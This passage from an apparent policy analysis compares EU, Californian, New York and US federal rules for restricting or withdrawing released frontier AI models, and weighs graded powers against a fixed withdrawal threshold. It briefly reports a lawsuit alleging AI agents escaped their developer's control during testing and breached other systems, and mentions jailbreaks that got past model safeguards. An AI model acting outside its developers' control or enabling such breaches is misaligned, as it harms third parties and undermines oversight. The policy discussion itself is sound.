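Companies also have procedural rights. A recital in the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives them the protections of an earlier EU regulation on product safety. That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases, whereas the US government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

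The Commission's "request" has legal force because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU had amended the Act the month before, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems, but kept its supervision of general-purpose models. *Article 91* of the amended Act still lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developers of these models. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have requested a withdrawal.

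The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further than their own policies. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to develop, sell or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the company must take appropriate measures before proceeding. These include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards, and reassessing the risks.

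OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The signatories have therefore accepted that they might have to withdraw a released model, even though OpenAI's own framework has no such provision. But each company defines acceptable risk for itself, and the AI Office supervises. A developer that considers its safeguards sufficient will conclude that it need not withdraw the model, and the AI Office would have to find evidence that it was wrong.

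### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let the state take a dangerous model off the market.

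California's SB 53 makes the wording of company policies more important than it used to be. If a developer's framework included a duty to withdraw a model, the state could penalise the company for ignoring it, but if the framework requires only a review, the state can check only whether the company carried one out. Developers therefore have some reason to promise less, although the law also makes the promises they do make more reliable.

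California has also used older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate protection, admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, and obstructed the state's investigation. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

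EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation. That is trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts a very large number of violations, so an injunction would matter more. The case concerns how OpenAI tests its models, and the state's lawyers contrast those tests in the complaint with public products, which have more safeguards. Ordering OpenAI to improve the tests would address the danger the state describes, but withdrawing ChatGPT would not.

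New York came closer to banning dangerous releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after she and the legislature agreed to drop the ban and bring the law close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The ban would probably have led to litigation over which risks are unreasonable, but it would have given a court or regulator a say in that judgement, which the final law leaves to the companies.

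### Federal powers and proposals

The export controls that the Commerce Department used in June 2026 were poorly suited to judging whether a model was safe, because they regulate what foreigners can obtain. If Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones, an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable's jailbreak, while a British hospital would have lost access. The department did not have to publish its evidence, consult other departments formally or try a milder measure first. The main export-control statute also exempts most decisions from the usual rules on challenging federal agencies in court.

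Officials can use this power quickly, which could be valuable in an emergency. They can also ease restrictions selectively, as they did when they later let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable stayed offline. But they made each decision without published criteria, so Anthropic could not tell in advance what would satisfy them, and other developers learned little about how to avoid the same restrictions.

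By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

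Requiring approval before release would let the government stop a model before anyone depends on it, when doing so harms customers least. The government would still need a rule for released models that sets out what kind of new evidence justifies reversing an approval. Agencies within the Commerce Department had reportedly approved Fable 5 before Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards.

The SAFE AI Act's liability provisions would give developers a financial reason to withdraw a model that might harm outsiders. This could help with agents that break into other companies' systems, because the victim can often show what happened. It would do less to prevent a pandemic, since the damage could far exceed what any company could pay.

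### Proposals to halt training

Some campaigners want governments to stop developers from building more powerful models. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. It did not mention withdrawing existing products either.

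Both proposals are about what future systems might do, and neither depends on a finding that a model on sale is too dangerous. Someone could therefore support a halt and still think that Fable 5 and Astra should stay in service. A halt might even strengthen the case for keeping them, because developers would have time to improve the safeguards of a fixed set of models, and defenders could adapt to abilities that had stopped growing. Even if existing models are safe enough to sell, training much stronger ones may not be safe.

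### Graded powers or a fixed line

The table compares the rules for models that are already in use.

| Rule | What triggers action | Who decides | Milder measures | Effect on a released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Evidence that safeguards are not working | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Preferred | Review of safeguards; no stated duty to withdraw |
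| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 to February 2026 | Required safeguards not available | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Required first | Withdrawal if interim measures fail |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Model reaches a chemical or biological threshold | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | No fixed sequence | At least ASL-3 protections; freedom to pause |
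| Google DeepMind's framework | Review of the safety case | Company | No fixed sequence | Possible new safeguards; no apparent duty to withdraw |
| EU AI Act | Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Dialogue optional | Possible restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk unacceptable by the company's own criteria | Company, supervised by the AI Office | Depends on what is necessary | Possible restriction, withdrawal or recall |
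| California's SB 53 | Breach of the company's framework or of the law's reporting rules | Attorney general and courts | Not applicable | Penalties; no power to withdraw |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Breach of similar duties | State authorities | Not applicable | Penalties; no power to withdraw |
| US export controls | Risk that foreigners will misuse the technology | Commerce Department | Not required | Licence requirement, which can force a shutdown |

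Most of these rules set no fixed point at which a developer must withdraw a model. An obvious objection is that developers will always restrict a model rather than withdraw it, because they can always propose another filter. The lack of voluntary recalls so far supports this objection, and a company that decides for itself whether milder measures have failed has a strong interest in deciding that they haven't.

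But a fixed threshold can be worse than none if it depends on the wrong thing. If a Critical rating had meant automatic withdrawal, OpenAI would have had to take GPT-6 Cyber away from the people using it to repair Linux and Firefox. It would also have had a strong reason to avoid the rating. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI could have argued that attacks on one browser and one operating system were not enough. Graded rules give a developer less reason to understate what its model can do. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy, under which it had benefited from not declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

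A threshold based on failed safeguards would avoid much of this problem, because outsiders can test whether a jailbreak works. It could not cover every universal jailbreak, because then hardly any model would stay on sale. But a rule could require a developer to block anonymous users from a model if a jailbreak gave them dangerous abilities they could not get elsewhere and the developer had not fixed it within, say, two weeks. Vetted users could keep their access, and the public version could return once an independent tester had confirmed the fix.

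Such a rule would have left Fable online in June, because other models could do everything Amazon's researchers had shown. The rule might have applied to GPT-5.5 in April, when UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for it. GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, and Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If the rule had applied, OpenAI would have had two weeks to fix the jailbreak before it had to restrict access.

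The rule would have drawbacks. Any deadline is somewhat arbitrary, and an attacker could do serious damage in two weeks, so a regulator would also need the power to act sooner in an emergency. Developers might put less effort into finding jailbreaks in their own models if finding one started the countdown. Allowing time for repairs would reduce that temptation, and a regulator could reduce it further by starting the countdown later for a company that reported the problem itself.

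The EU already has most of the legal powers needed to withdraw a model, including the power to evaluate it and a procedure for hearing the company. But it has not published a description of the failure that would lead to a withdrawal. Anthropic's 2024 policy described such a failure but left Anthropic to judge whether it had occurred. The European Commission could adopt a similar test under its existing powers and have someone other than the developer apply it.
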